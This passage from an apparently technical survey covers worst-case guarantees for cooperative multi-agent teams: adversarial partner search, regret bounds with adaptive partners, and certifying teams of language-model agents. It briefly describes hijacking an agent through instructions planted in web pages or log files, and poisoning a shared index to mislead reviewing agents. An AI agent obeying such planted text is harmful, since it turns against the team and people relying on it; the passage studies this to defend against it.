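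Suppose the partner that lifted 60% of the time leaves after the log is complete, and its replacement lifts 20% of the time. The estimate for "always lift" remains 0.6, although the true return is now 0.2. A larger log makes this worse because it moves the confidence limit closer to 0.6, the return with the old partner.

If the designer knows both partners' action probabilities, they can multiply the weight by the missing ratio. A recorded lift by the partner then counts $0.2/0.6$, or one third, as much, and a recorded failure to lift counts twice as much. This works only if the old partner sometimes took each action the new one might take. Otherwise, the designer can subtract the allowance for partners within a distance $\epsilon$ of a listed one, but that allowance is often too large to leave a useful limit.

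A partner that reacts to events within an episode by a fixed rule causes less trouble, because the probability of each reaction to a given history is the same under either policy and therefore cancels. If the partner learns from one episode to the next, its rule can change, and old records may not match its current behavior.

### Searching for the worst partner

Random misbehaviour is a weak test of a team that may include a Byzantine member. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) took control of one unit in a five-unit StarCraft II team and ran 500 games for each method of choosing that unit's actions.

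| How the controlled unit acts | Average team reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| Random actions | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| The action its own network rates lowest | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Policy trained to minimize the team's reward | 9.39 | 0% |

The trained attacker hid until its team was nearly defeated, then moved towards the enemy and usually died too. A variant cut the team's reward to 9.35, so testing with random actions instead would have set the upper limit on the guaranteed return at least 1.75 too high. Lin and colleagues did nearly as much damage by altering only what the unit observed. There may be more damaging attacks that none of these attackers found.

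A search can also choose which member fails and when. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) train one component, the Switcher, to make these choices and another to control the faulty member's actions. They prove that the resulting game has a unique minimax value, but a network trained in the game is not guaranteed to achieve it.

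The search has to cover the same set of partners as the certificate. Like ROTATE, *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) keeps searched partners from sabotaging the task. It allows only rational partners, whose policies are each optimal with some possible teammate. A saboteur is not a valid counterexample to a certificate that covers only competent partners. If the certificate covers Byzantine members, however, a saboteur is a valid counterexample, and a search limited to rational partners can miss the worst Byzantine member.

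An earlier approach built a standard set of bad partners. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) introduced RADAR, which trains a team against antagonists, agents rewarded for lowering the team's return. RADAR picks the share of antagonists at random for each training phase so that the team does not learn to handle only one number of failures.

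The test suite contains 40 cases. In ten, unfamiliar but cooperative agents fill half the team. In the other thirty, antagonists fill a quarter, half or three quarters of the team, with ten cases for each share. Each case runs 50 times, and the worst-case score is the lowest average for any case, adjusted for the number of remaining members. In a pursuit game and a simulated factory, RADAR had the best worst-case score in every setting except the smallest pursuit game, where three other methods were about as good. The ordinary cooperative methods did especially badly in a factory with 16 agents compared with one with four, although a larger team has more spare members to make up for a failure.

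Phan and colleagues trained the antagonists beforehand, not against the teams under test. Every team therefore faces the same opponents, which makes comparisons between methods fairer in one respect, but these opponents are weaker than an attacker trained to exploit a particular team's flaws. They also used RADAR to produce the test agents, which may favour teams that RADAR trained. For both reasons, the minimum return over the 40 cases may be well above the team's guaranteed return.

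### Whether robustness carries over

Testing a team against every kind of change takes a lot of computing, so it would help to know whether a team that withstands one kind also withstands others. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), is the largest study of this question. It covers 18 tasks in four simulated settings: a pair of robotic hands, swarms of quadrotors, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. For each task, they trained teams using 34 configurations of the learning algorithms, with five random seeds each, and evaluated them under 27 conditions. The 82,620 experiments took about 230,000 hours of computing on graphics processors.

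One condition had no disturbance, and the others used each of 13 disturbances to measure both robustness and resilience. Robustness is the return while the disturbance continues. Resilience is the return when an episode starts from the state the disturbance caused, with no further disturbance. A quadrotor team might reach its targets easily after a disturbance ends but fail to hold position while sensor noise continues.

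Six of the thirteen disturbances affect observations, six affect actions, and one changes the environment, for example by altering the density of obstacles. Each observation or action disturbance applies to either one member or the whole team, and is random, chosen to do the most damage at the current step, or learned to do the most damage over the episode.

Robustness to one type of disturbance carried over poorly to others. Scores correlated significantly less across observation, action and environment disturbances than within each category. The same was true of disturbances to one member compared with disturbances to the whole team. The tests establish only that these correlations are lower, not that they are zero, although Li and colleagues describe the categories as uncorrelated. They also cite earlier cases of this pattern, including one in which the Bayesian-game method for Byzantine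 members produced teams that withstood altered actions but remained vulnerable to altered observations. A certificate for sensor noise, such as one from randomized smoothing, is therefore little evidence that a team can withstand a hijacked robot.

High performance without disturbances predicted robustness and resilience under mild disturbances, but predicted them less well as disturbances became more severe. Scores from normal operation are therefore least informative about severe changes, which matter most for a worst-case guarantee.

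In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting had a larger effect than switching algorithms. Using the best settings for each task raised performance without disturbances by an average of 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. Robustness also continued to change after ordinary performance had levelled off, so two saved versions of a network with equal scores may have very different guaranteed returns. A certificate should therefore identify the exact version it covers.

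The study gives less information about the worst case than its scale suggests. Its main robustness measure is an average over disturbances, although the environment score takes the worst of 50 sampled runs. In the main description, a disturbed member follows its altered policy only 20% of the time, which is much milder than a Byzantine takeover, but in the appendix the learned attack on one member has full control of it. None of the disturbances replaces a member with a competent newcomer that follows different conventions, so the study does not test whether any of these forms of robustness help when a member is replaced.

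### Failures in an unchanged team

A team whose members have not changed can also fail if it starts in a situation they handle inconsistently. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) look for such situations with a method called DisQ. It applies to agents that estimate the return expected from each action. Since all members earn the same reward, their highest estimates should roughly agree. DisQ adds up the differences between these estimates at the start of an episode and runs the episode only if the total exceeds a threshold. In their experiments, they used 25 initial episodes to set the threshold so that about one start in ten exceeds it.

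They combined this filter with random starts and with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the starting positions that led to the lowest rewards. The tests covered four games, teams of two to six agents, and agents with shared or separate networks. Each method could run up to 1,000 episodes and was repeated 25 times. An episode counted as a failure if its reward fell within roughly the lowest 5% of rewards under random testing, so about 5% of episodes in random testing fail by definition. The table shows the share of executed episodes that failed in four of the 16 team configurations.

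| Team | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Two agents covering landmarks, separate networks | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Three agents covering landmarks, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight and wizard fighting zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

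In the first row, the genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing needed 25,000 episodes to find 1,250. In the third, the filter made both methods worse. The filter made no practical difference in the zombie game, where 63% to 85% of failures occurred without the estimates ever differing by more than the threshold. Even with two agents covering landmarks, when the agents had separate networks, the estimates differed by that much only later in the episode in 60% of failures, so a check at the start missed them. The filter was also unreliable for partly trained agents, whose estimates are poor.

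Not every failure in these counts is a failure of coordination, because one agent acting badly can also cause a low reward. When Gross and colleagues checked this in the landmark game, agents with separate networks collided in 48% of the failed episodes and 22% of the others, so collisions and failures are related but often occur separately.

The targeted search selected bad starts, so the 22.7% in the first row does not estimate how often the team will fail in operation. For the same reason, a designer cannot apply the rule of three to a targeted search that finds no failures. Targeted and random tests therefore need separate runs. Random starts gave failure rates between 0% and 5.6% under a stricter threshold, set two standard deviations below each team's mean reward.

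These tests vary the starts but keep the same partners. To use DisQ after a teammate is replaced, the designer would need the newcomer's value estimates, which a robot from another company is unlikely to reveal. A single bad start refutes a certificate that guarantees the stated return from every start, but not one that guarantees only the expected return over random starts.

### The interval between proof and attack

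A proved lower bound $b$ and a partner $\mu'$ that a search has found enclose the unknown guaranteed return $W(\pi)$:

$$b \le W(\pi) \le J(\pi,\mu')$$

For the team that uses the main aisle for ten steps, the worst case is at least 0 because rewards are never negative, and the short-sighted attacker shows that it is at most 5. The attacker that plans ahead lowers the upper bound to 1, and the backward calculation raises the lower bound to 1. Only the backward calculation could show that the second attack was the worst possible.

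Better attacks can lower the upper end of the interval but never raise the lower end. Raising the lower end takes a tighter proof or a smaller partner set. If the operator needs a return below $b$, the certificate is sufficient. If the operator needs more than the upper end, no proof can help, and the policy or the partner set has to change. If the required return lies inside the interval, the evidence is inconclusive.

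The upper end usually comes from sampled episodes, so it needs a confidence limit too. The lowest of many noisy averages tends to be too low, because it partly reflects bad luck. The designer should therefore pick the worst partner from one batch of runs and measure the return with that partner again in a new batch. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 10, and 1,000 new episodes with that partner average 4.2. With 97.5% confidence, the true average return with this partner is at most 4.63. If a lower bound of 3.4 also holds with 97.5% confidence, the interval from 3.4 to 4.63 contains the guaranteed return with at least 95% confidence.

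The lower and upper ends must refer to the same policy, partner set, starting conditions and measure of return. The lower limit from Zorzi and colleagues' method bounds the average return with the teammates in the log, so it cannot serve as $b$ for a worst-case certificate. Maximin training tries to raise the lowest return over a finite list of partners. That return is the exact worst case for the list, but only an upper end for any larger set that includes it.

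If the team scores below the proved bound under attack, and still does so in new runs, the proof contains an error, its model of the environment is wrong, or the attacker is outside the set of partners the guarantee covers. The designer should find out which before relying on the guarantee.

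## Members who adapt or hide their behaviour during operation

The guarantees so far apply to policies that the designer fixes before deployment. A team can also keep learning while it runs, updating its policy after each episode. But it can learn only from what its partners do, and a dangerous partner may behave well for a long time.

### Security regret and the response gap

Suppose the planner in a Byzantine team MDP faces the same hidden coalition for $K$ episodes. In episode $k$ it uses policy $\pi_k$ and has an expected return of $m_k$ against the coalition's actual behaviour. Let $W(\pi_k)$ be the policy's guaranteed return and $v$ the security value, both against this coalition. Sun and Wang split the security regret into two parts:

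$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(v - W(\pi_k)\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}(v - m_k) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(m_k - W(\pi_k)\big)$$

The first sum on the right is the return regret, which compares the security value with the team's actual return. The second is the response gap, which measures how much less damage the actual attacks did than the worst attacks would have done. It is never negative, because no attack can push the return below the guaranteed return.

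In the crate task, suppose three robots follow a plan in which two lift and one carries, and an intruder controls one of the lifters. The security value is 1. Over ten episodes, the intruder lifts as instructed nine times and idles once, so the team earns 9.1 and its return regret is 0.9. The response gap is 8.1, because the intruder could have cut the return to 0.1 in each of the other nine episodes. The security regret is the sum of the two, which is 9.

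Return regret can also be negative. A robot that always lifts with one willing partner earns 1 per crate and the security value is 0.1, so its return regret is −0.9 per crate. Its response gap is 1 and its security regret is 0.1.

### A perfect record that hides a weakness

Sun and Wang prove that no learning method can keep security regret low against every possible attacker. Their example has two agents and lasts one step. The team chooses a bit $x$ and the hijacked partner secretly chooses a bit $u$. The reward depends on a third bit $\theta$, a fixed property of the environment that the team does not know.

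| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Team plays $\theta$ | 1 | 1 |
| Team plays the other bit | 1 | 0 |

The partner always plays 0. The team then earns 1 in every episode whatever it does, so its return regret is zero and its records are the same for $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$.

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the team plays 0 in episode $k$. If $\theta = 0$, its guaranteed return is $p_k$ and its security regret for that episode is $1 - p_k$. If $\theta = 1$, its security regret is $p_k$. The two regrets sum to 1 in each episode and to $K$ over all episodes, so for at least one value of $\theta$ the expected security regret is at least $K/2$. A team that tosses a fair coin has a regret of exactly $K/2$ in both cases, so no method has a better worst case.

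The result holds even if the team knows which member is hijacked, because the team still has no information about the rewards when the partner plays 1. It learns nothing about $\theta$ from even a thousand successful episodes with a well-behaved partner. With a correct model of the environment, the backward calculation would find $\theta$ without any learning. A single drill in which the operator makes the partner play 1 would also reveal $\theta$.

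### Learning from an attacker that attacks

Sun and Wang also give a learning method with a positive guarantee. With $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ joint actions, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{security regret}] \le \tilde{O}\big(H^2 S\sqrt{AK}\big) + \mathbb{E}[\text{response gap}]$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms. If the attacker always makes the worst attack on the current policy, the response gap is zero and the average security regret per episode tends to zero. If each attack is within $\epsilon$ of the worst, the average tends to at most $\epsilon$. The team therefore has the best guarantee of learning to defend itself against an attacker that does as much damage as it can.

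The hidden constants are large. The example with the bits has one step, one state and four joint actions. The bound from the full formula falls below $K$, the largest possible regret, only after about 5.1 million episodes, even if every attack is the worst possible.

The method may also be impractical to run. Before each episode, it must solve a difficult optimization problem to choose a probability distribution over policies. Sun and Wang assume an oracle, a subroutine that supplies a nearly optimal answer, and do not prove that any algorithm can find such an answer in polynomial time. The theorem also requires the same coalition in every episode. If an intruder takes over a second robot in episode 500, the security value may change.

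Even when these conditions hold, the bound only limits how far the team's policies fall short of $v$ on average. It does not certify a minimum return, because $v$ and the response gap are both unknown to the team. To certify one, the designer still needs a model to compute the guaranteed return of one of the learned policies.

### What each switch costs

A hidden partner can also change its policy from one episode to the next. Game theorists study this problem as an uninformed Markov game, in which the learner sees the state and its own rewards but not the other player's actions. Online learning usually compares the learner with the best single policy in hindsight, and the shortfall is called external regret. This benchmark is too demanding when episodes are long. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that external regret must be of order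 $\min(\sqrt{2^H K}, K)$ in the worst case, where $K$ is the number of episodes and $H$ is the number of steps in each. With 20 steps per episode, regret can keep growing in proportion to $K$ for about a million episodes.

A weaker benchmark, the empirical Nash value, has been proposed. It is the highest return a policy could guarantee if the partner could choose, in each state, any behaviour it had used there in some episode. If the partner never changes, the benchmark equals the return from the best response to it.

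A single bad episode can lower this benchmark sharply. Suppose the partner in the two-robot crate task lifts in 999 of 1,000 episodes and idles in one. The benchmark is then 0.1 per episode, or 100 in total, because idling is the worst behaviour on record. A robot that always lifts earns 999, so a team can have no regret against this benchmark and still earn far less than it could have.

With a partner that never changes, Liu and colleagues' algorithm has a regret of order $\sqrt{K}$. A change can make everything the learner knows about its partner out of date, so it may have to start learning again. If the partner's policy stays constant for $L$ equal stretches of $K/L$ episodes, the total is

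$$L \times \sqrt{K/L} = \sqrt{LK}$$

Over 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, the bound is 100 for one stretch, 200 for four and 1,000 for a hundred. If the partner changes after every episode, the bound is 10,000, which is vacuous for a task whose reward is at most 1 per episode.

The algorithm needs no warning of the changes. Its regret is at most of order

$$\min\left(\sqrt{K} + (CK)^{1/3},\; \sqrt{LK}\right)$$

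where $C$ measures how much the partner's behaviour varies over all episodes. A partner that changes constantly but only slightly has a large $L$ and a small $C$. Since $C$ is at most of order $K$, the regret is never worse than of order $K^{2/3}$, or about 460 in 10,000 episodes. Knowing that switches are rare therefore improves the bound only if there are fewer than about 20 of them.

In a later paper, *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain why changes harm performance so much. In a warehouse version of their example, a planner judges an aisle by its average past delay. The aisle is clear for the first 900 trips, and then a new partner blocks it for the last 100, adding a delay of 1 per trip. Even if the planner updates the average after every trip, its estimate reaches only 0.1 by the end. The delays on the blocked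 trips total 100, but the planner's estimates for them add up to only about 5.

Discarding old trips helps the planner notice the change but leaves it with less data. If it keeps only the last $w$ trips out of $K$, the loss from slow adaptation is about $w$, and the loss from repeatedly relearning the same things from noisy data is about $K/\sqrt{w}$. With $K = 1{,}000$ and $w = 100$, each loss is about 100. Keeping only ten trips reduces the first loss to about 10 but raises the second to about 316.

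The later paper's new algorithm avoids this trade-off. However often the partner changes, the algorithm's regret is of order $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, where $A$ now counts only the learner's actions. But the algorithm may have to track up to $(HK+1)^S$ candidate predictions of future losses, which is about $10^{40}$ with ten steps, ten states and 1,000 episodes. A limit on the number of switches is therefore still useful, because the earlier algorithm is efficient.

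Both papers assume that the partner commits to a policy before each episode. This policy may depend on the step and the state, but not on earlier events in the episode. Neither result bounds security regret on its own. As Sun and Wang point out, how much a partner changes is unrelated to how close its behaviour is to the worst. The partner in the bit example never changes, yet its response gap can grow in proportion to $K$.

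### Partners who change slowly

People working with a new machine tend to adjust their behaviour gradually. Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a driver getting used to an autopilot. They limit the size of each change instead of the number of changes. Let $T$ be the number of episodes. In every state, the absolute changes in the partner's action probabilities from one episode to the next must sum to at most about $T^{-\alpha}$. The learner's external regret is then at most of order

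$$T^{\max(1 - 3\alpha/7,\; 1/4)}$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$ and 10,000 episodes, the partner can change by 0.01 per episode, so a complete change of behaviour takes at least 200 episodes. Ignoring constants, the regret is about 1,390, or 0.14 per episode. With $\alpha = 1$, it is about 0.02 per episode. If $\alpha = 0$, so that large changes can happen at any time, no efficient algorithm can keep the regret growing more slowly than $T$, provided that learning parity with noise is as hard as researchers believe. (That problem is to recover a hidden rule from examples, some of which are wrong.)

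The learner in this theorem has much more information than Sun and Wang's. It knows the environment and sees the partner's whole policy after each episode. One of its methods restarts learning at regular intervals. A restart abruptly changes the learner's behaviour, which might unsettle a human partner, so Radanovic and colleagues also designed a method that gives recent episodes more weight and changes the learner's behaviour gradually.

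They go on to derive a bound on the return itself. A task is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if the first agent's part in some best joint policy earns at least $\lambda$ times the optimum, minus $\mu$ times the current return, whatever the partner does. The average return then satisfies

$$\bar V \ge \frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}\,\mathrm{OPT} - \frac{\text{regret}}{(1+\mu)\,T} - \text{a term that vanishes in long episodes}$$

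where OPT is the highest return the two agents could earn together. Suppose two robots work independently and each can contribute half of the maximum reward. The task is smooth with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\mu = 0$, so the learner is guaranteed about half the optimum in the long run. This is what it could earn alone.

The two-robot crate task is not smooth for any positive $\lambda$, because the best joint policy is for both robots to lift, but a robot that lifts earns nothing if its partner idles. The bound is therefore vacuous, as it has to be when one partner can prevent any reward. Replacing a robot with an unfamiliar one even once also violates the slow-change condition, because one swap can change the action probabilities completely.

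### Partners who respond to the learner

External regret takes the partner's recorded actions as given, but a partner who adapts would have acted differently under a different policy. Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Each earns 0.6 per round, compared with 0.2 when both defect. The recorded actions are all cooperative, and defecting against them would have earned more in every round. External regret therefore grows without limit, even though the partner would have retaliated if the player had defected.

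*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) uses a benchmark called adaptive regret, which accounts for how the partner reacts to the learner. It compares the learner's long-run average payoff with what the learner would have earned by following the best strategy in a given set from the start, with the partner reacting to that strategy.

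One of their examples is a small repeated game with the following payoffs:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays 1 until the learner plays 2, and then plays 3 forever. The other plays 2 until the learner plays 1, and then plays 3 forever. The learner could earn 2 per round with either partner if it knew which one it had, but its first move may permanently spoil the cooperation. Its best strategy is to pick an action at random and stick to it, which earns 1.5 on average and leaves an adaptive regret of 0.5.

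An obvious remedy is to consider only forgiving partners. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner *open-ended* if, whatever has happened so far, committing to any one of the given strategies always leads to the same long-run average payoff for that strategy. They prove that learning can still fail, using a repeated version of the lever game. With ten levers, the construction depends on how the learner explores:

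- If the learner eventually settles on one lever, the partner pulls levers at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, it would cooperate only on a lever that the learner was unlikely to choose. The adaptive regret is at least about 0.8.
- If the learner never stops trying new levers, the partner predicts how long it will stay with the current one and pulls at random for that long. Every lever would eventually pay 1 per round, but the learner always leaves too early. The adaptive regret is at least about 0.9.

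A learner can also choose at random whether to settle or keep exploring. Combining the two constructions gives an adaptive regret of at least about 0.32 for every learner.

Learning is possible with *flexible* partners, a narrower class. With a flexible partner, a strategy's average payoff over a limited number of rounds reliably estimates its long-run payoff, and the number of rounds needed does not depend on the past. But many reasonable partners are not flexible. For example, a partner using fictitious play, a common learning rule, chooses the best response to the other player's average past behaviour. In the game above, if the learner has played 1 for a thousand rounds, this partner will not switch to 2 until the learner has played 2 for more than a thousand rounds.

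The impossibility proof relies on a partner that knows the learner's algorithm and exploits it. For learners that are not guaranteed to settle, the proof may also need a partner whose strategy no computer could carry out. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable learner could succeed with every computable open-ended partner. They suggest assuming that partners adapt rationally, for example by using the simplest strategy that is a best response to their beliefs about the learner, but they do not prove a guarantee under this assumption.

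### How much a partner may remember

In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) study what restrictions make learning with adaptive partners possible. They measure regret against a benchmark that may change its strategy over time and to which the other players react. They prove that average regret can tend to zero only if the benchmark changes slowly enough and both the benchmark and the other players have imperfect memories.

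Limiting a player's memory to a fixed number of rounds is not enough, because the player can use its own actions to carry information forward. For example, the unforgiving partners in the small game above need to remember only one round, because a partner that played 3 in the last round plays 3 again.

The paper therefore uses a stronger condition, in which the influence of the past fades exponentially. If two histories have the same last $\ell$ rounds, the ratio of the partner's probabilities for any action after them must lie between $1-\gamma^{\ell+1}$ and its reciprocal, where $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and nine shared rounds, earlier events can change a probability by only about 0.1%.

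This condition excludes many ordinary robots. With $\ell = 0$, it applies to any two histories, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ no event can more than double the probability of any action or cut it by more than half. A robot that always stops when someone enters its aisle and otherwise drives on violates the condition for every $\gamma$.

One of the paper's algorithms has a guarantee when the other players also change their strategies slowly. It brings average regret below $\epsilon$ if the number of rounds is at least of order $\Delta/\epsilon^4$, where $\Delta$ is the total change in the other players' strategies and the benchmark's. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, this means 10,000 rounds per unit of change, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also requires every player to choose each action with at least some minimum probability, which rules out deterministic policies.

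### A known class of partners and a safe fallback

A designer who has a good idea of how partners will behave, but may be wrong, can aim for high returns with the expected partners and a guaranteed minimum return with all others. In *Cooperating with a Markovian Ad Hoc Teammate*, Chakraborty and Stone (2013) prove such a guarantee for two players in a repeated game with a shared, known payoff table.

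The expected partners choose their actions based on features of the history, such as the last joint action or whether the learner has played "heads" an even number of times. Each feature's next value must depend only on the current feature values and actions. The designer supplies an ordered list of $n$ candidate features, some of which the partner uses. The learner fits one model using the first feature, another using the first two, and so on, then picks the smallest model that predicts at least as well as the larger ones. It plans its actions with this model and occasionally explores to check it.

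With such a partner, the learner's average return comes within $5\epsilon$ of the best possible, with high probability, after a number of rounds of order

$$\frac{N n^3 T^3}{\epsilon^7}$$

where $T$ is the planning horizon and $N$ is the number of combinations of values that the features it needs can take. Suppose the partner reacts only to the last joint action in a game with two actions each, so $N = 4$. With five candidate features, a horizon of ten rounds and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to $5\times 10^{12}$ rounds, before constants and logarithms. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the permitted loss is then 0.5.

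With any other partner, the learner's long-run average return is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within $2\epsilon$ of the security value. The learner knows the payoff table and can compute the security value in advance, so a partner cannot hide a weakness as in the example with the bits. From time to time, the learner compares its average return with the security value. If the average is too low, it switches to a policy that guarantees the security value until the average recovers.

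Suppose the learner in the two-robot crate task earns nothing for 100 rounds because it lifts while its partner always idles. It must then carry parcels for 400 rounds to raise its average to 0.08, close to the security value of 0.1. A guarantee on the long-run average therefore allows long periods of low returns, especially early on.

The main theorem also assumes that a policy's long-run average return does not depend on where it starts. The unforgiving partners violate this assumption because one wrong action permanently lowers the return. Chakraborty and Stone say their approach extends to such partners with a different definition of the best achievable return. The learner could then aim only for the best return still available after it has explored.

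The fallback works because every round of a matrix game starts afresh. In the two-aisle warehouse, however, a hijacked robot can trap the others, and switching to the side aisle afterwards earns nothing for the rest of the episode. To guarantee a minimum return in every episode, the designer would have to certify the fallback policy from every state in which the learner might switch to it, and make sure the learner switches before the team can leave those states.

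## Applying the guarantees to teams of language-model agents

A language model can join a team as an agent that reads messages, calls software tools and writes text for its teammates. Its provider may upgrade the model, or its operator may replace it with another company's. An attacker may also take over the agent without changing its software, by planting instructions in a web page or log file that the agent reads.

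The definition of a certificate still applies to teams of language-model agents, but most methods of computing one don't work for them. A conversation has far too many possible states for the backward calculation. The bound for partners close to a listed one also fails, because small differences in the probability of each word add up over a long message. Two models can therefore be almost as far apart as the measure allows, even if their messages usually mean the same thing.

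### A bound on improvement during training

*TeamTR* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for teams whose members take turns adding messages to a shared text. Training updates one agent at a time. Each update changes the text the other agents see, so conversations recorded before it are a poor guide for the next update. TeamTR therefore collects new conversations after every update and limits how far each agent may move from its old policy.

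The limit $\delta$ applies to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over the situations the team encounters. If an update respects it, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\delta} - \frac{\zeta}{1-\gamma}$$

$L$ is the estimated gain if the team kept encountering the same situations as before. The second term penalizes the change in those situations, and the third allows for estimation error. $A_{\max}$ is the largest amount by which one action can be better or worse than the policy's average.

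Updating all $n$ agents in turn adds $n$ such penalties. Reusing the old conversations raises the total to $n(n+1)/2$, or 36 instead of 8 for a team of eight. In a test on mathematics problems, teams of eight small models reached 87.9% accuracy with TeamTR and 58.7% with reused conversations.

The bound is too loose to certify an improvement in most settings. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $A_{\max} = 1$ and the experiments' limit of $\delta = 0.01$, the penalty is 12.7. Staying within this limit lets an agent change its action probabilities only slightly, so its true gain in $L$ is at most $A_{\max}\sqrt{2\delta}/(1-\gamma)$, or 1.4. Shrinking $\delta$ does not help, because the maximum gain and the penalty are both proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$. For any $\gamma$ of 0.5 or more, the bound's right-hand side can never be positive. The standard single-agent bound avoids this problem because its penalty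 is proportional to $\delta$.

Xie and colleagues track a version of the bound during training, which they describe as a diagnostic rather than a literal guarantee. The theorem also requires that only one agent act at a time, so it does not cover agents that write or use tools simultaneously.

### The moment of replacement

Xie and colleagues prove that the bound keeps the same form after someone replaces an agent. The bound applies to later training updates and measures change from the new team's return. If a swap cuts the return from 0.8 to 0.2, the bound describes changes from 0.2. It does not guarantee a minimum return at the moment of replacement, and the researchers state that the replacement may itself lower the return.

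In one experiment, researchers trained a team of three models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then replaced the smallest with a newer model of 8 billion. Performance on a set of competition mathematics problems immediately dropped by 18%, even though the new model was larger than the one it replaced. Training the new model to imitate the old one in 500 sample situations before the swap prevented most of the drop.

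If the newcomer provably stayed within $\delta$ of its predecessor, the theorem would also bound the loss from the swap. With the same numbers as before, the bound would be 14.1. The highest possible return is only 10 for rewards between 0 and 1, so the bound would not guarantee a positive return. An operator who needs a minimum return on the first day has to establish it separately for the new team.

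### Pairing unfamiliar models

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) found in *The Collaboration Gap* that good results from each model alone do not guarantee good results from a team. They gave two agents the same 6×6 maze, with about half the cells hidden from each. Together the two maps showed every cell, and the agents had to agree on each move. Nobody told them how to describe positions. In one conversation, one agent gave the row first and its partner read the column first. Neither noticed at once because the start and goal were on the diagonal, where swapping row and column makes no difference.

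In a test of 32 models, most could solve mazes alone, even with the information split over two maps, but nearly all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair completed an average of 77% of the shortest route if o3 wrote the first message and 62% if GPT-4.1 mini did. A certificate for a pair would therefore have to specify which model writes first.

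The result most relevant to replacement is that two weak models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini, each scored higher when paired with a copy of itself than when paired with the other. A designer therefore cannot use the lower of the two self-play scores as a minimum for the mixed pair. These models are now old, and newer ones may coordinate much better, but a higher average would not guarantee a minimum score.

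### Voting as redundancy

Spare robots protected the crate task because any two healthy lifters were enough. The usual equivalent for language models is a vote. Suppose five reviewers each judge a piece of work wrongly 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If all five always fail together, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single reviewer.

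A majority vote can be wrong even more often than it would be if all five reviewers always failed on the same cases. Suppose that in one case out of six, exactly three reviewers, chosen at random, fail. Each reviewer is then wrong $\frac{1}{6} \times \frac{3}{5} = 10\%$ of the time, but the majority is wrong in 16.7% of cases.

| How the errors are related | Wrong majority |
|---|---|
| Independent, five reviewers | 0.9% |
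| Correlation of 0.6, unlimited reviewers | 4.9% |
| All five fail together | 10% |
| Worst possible pattern, five reviewers | 16.7% |

The second row uses a formula that Li and Hai (2026) derive in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. In their model, each vote depends partly on a factor that all voters share. If each is right with probability $p$ and the correlation is $\rho$, the error of an ever larger committee approaches

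$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Li and Hai also measured the correlations, using 174,384 votes by 28 models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Among open models from different developers, the average correlation was about 0.6. When one model answered the same question several times, the median was 1.00, so five copies of one model are close to a single reviewer.

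Voting can even be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Using different models also doesn't remove other shared causes of error. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points to search indexes, monitoring data and tools that several agents rely on. One false document in a shared index can mislead every reviewing agent that retrieves it.

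A certificate that assumes reviewers err independently therefore needs evidence that they do, and measured correlations describe only the questions in the sample. A designer who makes no assumption about how errors are correlated can require unanimous approval. The rate of wrong approvals is then at most the lowest error rate among the reviewers, here 10%, but the rule may block up to half of all good work.

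### Faults that spread

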